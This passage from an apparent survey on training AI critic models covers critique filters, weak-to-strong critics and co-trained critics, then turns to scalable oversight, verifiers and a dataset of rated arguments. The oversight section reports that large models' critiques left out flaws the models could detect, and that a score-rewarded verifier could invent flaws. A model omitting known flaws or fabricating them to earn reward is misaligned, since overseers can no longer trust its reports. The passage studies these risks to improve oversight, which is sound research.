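| None | 22.7 | 11.5 | 19.0 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 8.4 | 15.9 |
| Trained, gives only its verdict | 20.1 | 14.1 | 18.5 |
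| Trained, gives its full critique | 47.6 | 42.2 | 46.4 |

The untrained critic lowered the score, and the trained one more than doubled it. The last two rows come from the same critic, so a benchmark that checks only verdicts could not explain the difference between them. But the critiques often contain the exact wording to use, so much of the gain may come from giving a trained corrector's answers to an untrained one. A generator fine-tuned for grammar correction scored 52.5 alone and 54.5 with the critic.

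Many sentences have several good corrections, but the filter keeps only critiques that lead to the reference. In one test case, the trained critic kept generating requests for the reviser to switch between phrases meaning "a foundation for" and "a safeguard for", although both were acceptable. Chang and colleagues suggest that the limited set of references may have contributed to this. Taking only the edits that a majority of four critiques supported raised the score from 46.4 to 51.0.

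#### Weak critics for stronger models

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, used a filter to train a model on critiques from a weaker one. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, the weak model criticises each answer, and the strong model revises it. A critique passes the filter only if

(the revised answer is correct) and (the critique is relevant and useful)

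The second condition is needed because the strong model may correct itself even when the critique is irrelevant. The filter does not require the first answer to be wrong, so a harmless critique of a correct answer could also satisfy the first condition. The strong model then learns to answer as if it had seen the critique.

On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, training raised the strong model's average accuracy from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions from GPQA, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% during training, then fell to 39.3% by the end. Jin and colleagues did not train a model on unfiltered critiques, so these results don't show how much the filter helped.

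A test without training gives some indirect evidence. The researchers chose one critique per problem and gave it to the strong model along with each of its 16 drafts. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of the 16 final answers was right.

| Condition | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| Critique that had spoiled a correct answer, where one existed | 83.3 | 88.0 |
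| Random critique | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| Critique that had repaired a wrong answer, where one existed | 92.4 | 90.9 |

Whether a critique helped on GPQA depended on its quality. On IFEval, scores rose by about ten points even with the worst critiques, so most of the gain probably came from a second pass over the instructions. Each revised answer takes two calls to the strong model instead of one.

### Critics that keep up with the agent

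A critic trained with one agent learns about that agent's mistakes, so its advice may become less useful as the agent improves. In the Caddie experiments, Polezhaev and colleagues trained the Qwen3-4B agent itself on MuSiQue, which raised its success rate from 21.6% to 49.7%, slightly above what the untrained agent had reached with the critic's help. The original critic then added only 2.0 points, while a new critic trained with the improved agent added 13.9. When the agent searched Wikipedia, a setting in which the new critic had not trained, the original Wikipedia critic helped slightly more than the new one.

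Training both models together avoids having to replace the critic. In the method that Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, call ECHO, the agent attempts a task and receives a score. The critic reads the attempt and the score and writes several critiques, and the agent tries the task again with each. Both models then learn from the results. If the score rises from s₀ to s₁ on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

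ln((1 − s₀ + η)/(1 − s₁ + η))

where η is a small constant. This gives more credit for improving work that is already good. With η = 0.05, a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.41. Without this adjustment, the critic would have little reason to look for the last few faults in a nearly correct attempt.

Across four benchmarks covering shopping, household tasks, science experiments and search, Qwen3-4B averaged 77.9 after this training, compared with 70.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning without a critic. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 79.0 and 74.1. These comparisons measure the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of updating the critic. Li and colleagues also report that a frozen critic became less useful as the agent improved, consistent with the Caddie result. For writing tasks, Kim and colleagues also alternate between training the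 critic and training the reviser.

### Overseeing work that people cannot fully check

Every method above needs a way to score the revision, but people who oversee a capable model may not have a reliable one. Work on this problem goes back to the 2022 paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, in which Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI scored critiques by whether they helped people find flaws. They also found signs that large models' critiques left out flaws the models could detect, so a critique that lists few flaws may not mean that the work is sound.

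A critic trained on revisions could help an overseer if it learns on tasks with known answers and then works on tasks without them. The Caddie results give some support for this. After training on MuSiQue with Wikipedia search, the critic raised both tested agents' average success across three new tasks: web research, retail customer service and airline customer service. A critic trained on the supplied passages was less reliable, lowering Qwen3.8-27B's success on web research from 48.8% to 44.5%. The overseer would also need some evidence that the new tasks resemble the old ones. The filter from Jin and colleagues also needs correct answers during training, even though the weak critic does not.

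Better revisions also do not guarantee that a person can follow the critique, as the human comparisons by Yu and colleagues show. A reviewer may only need a hint that happens to work, but an overseer deciding whether to trust the work needs true and understandable reasons.

#### Checking the reported flaws

DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics system that DeepSeek released in November 2025, has a verifier that reads a proof, lists its flaws and scores it. If training rewarded only the score, the verifier could invent flaws in a bad proof and still be rewarded for correctly marking it down. A second check, called meta-verification, tests whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score, and the verifier's reward depends on the result.

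For the median function, such a check would reject the claim that sorted changes the original list, even though the verdict was right. Rejecting such claims leaves an overseer with fewer and more reliable complaints to read. But the check examines only what the verifier reported, so it cannot reveal a flaw that the verifier missed. Training still needs proofs with trustworthy scores to expose missed flaws.

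#### Arguments with no agreed answer

Questions in philosophy and policy often have no answer to test a revision against. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they disagree about the conclusion. The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, AI safety and voting. Experts gave each critique an overall rating from 0 to 1 and also rated it on specific points, including how central its target is to the argument, how strongly it attacks that target, whether its claims are correct, and whether it is clear.

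One text is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains a moral claim. This is wrong, because the premise is only about what someone believes, and the three raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique also rejects the argument, but on the correct grounds that the second premise assumes a moral claim, since it implies that her moral beliefs are true. The raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

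Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. To compare models more generally, Cooper and colleagues measured how often each model ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, giving errors more weight when the human ratings were further apart. GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080, compared with 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.173 for random guessing. Longer reasoning before the answer made little consistent difference. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge such arguments better.

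An overseer could use the dataset to choose or train a model that screens critiques, but high agreement with the ratings would not prove that the model has good judgement. One person provided most of the ratings. The long critiques the researchers wrote were also almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the style of those critiques.
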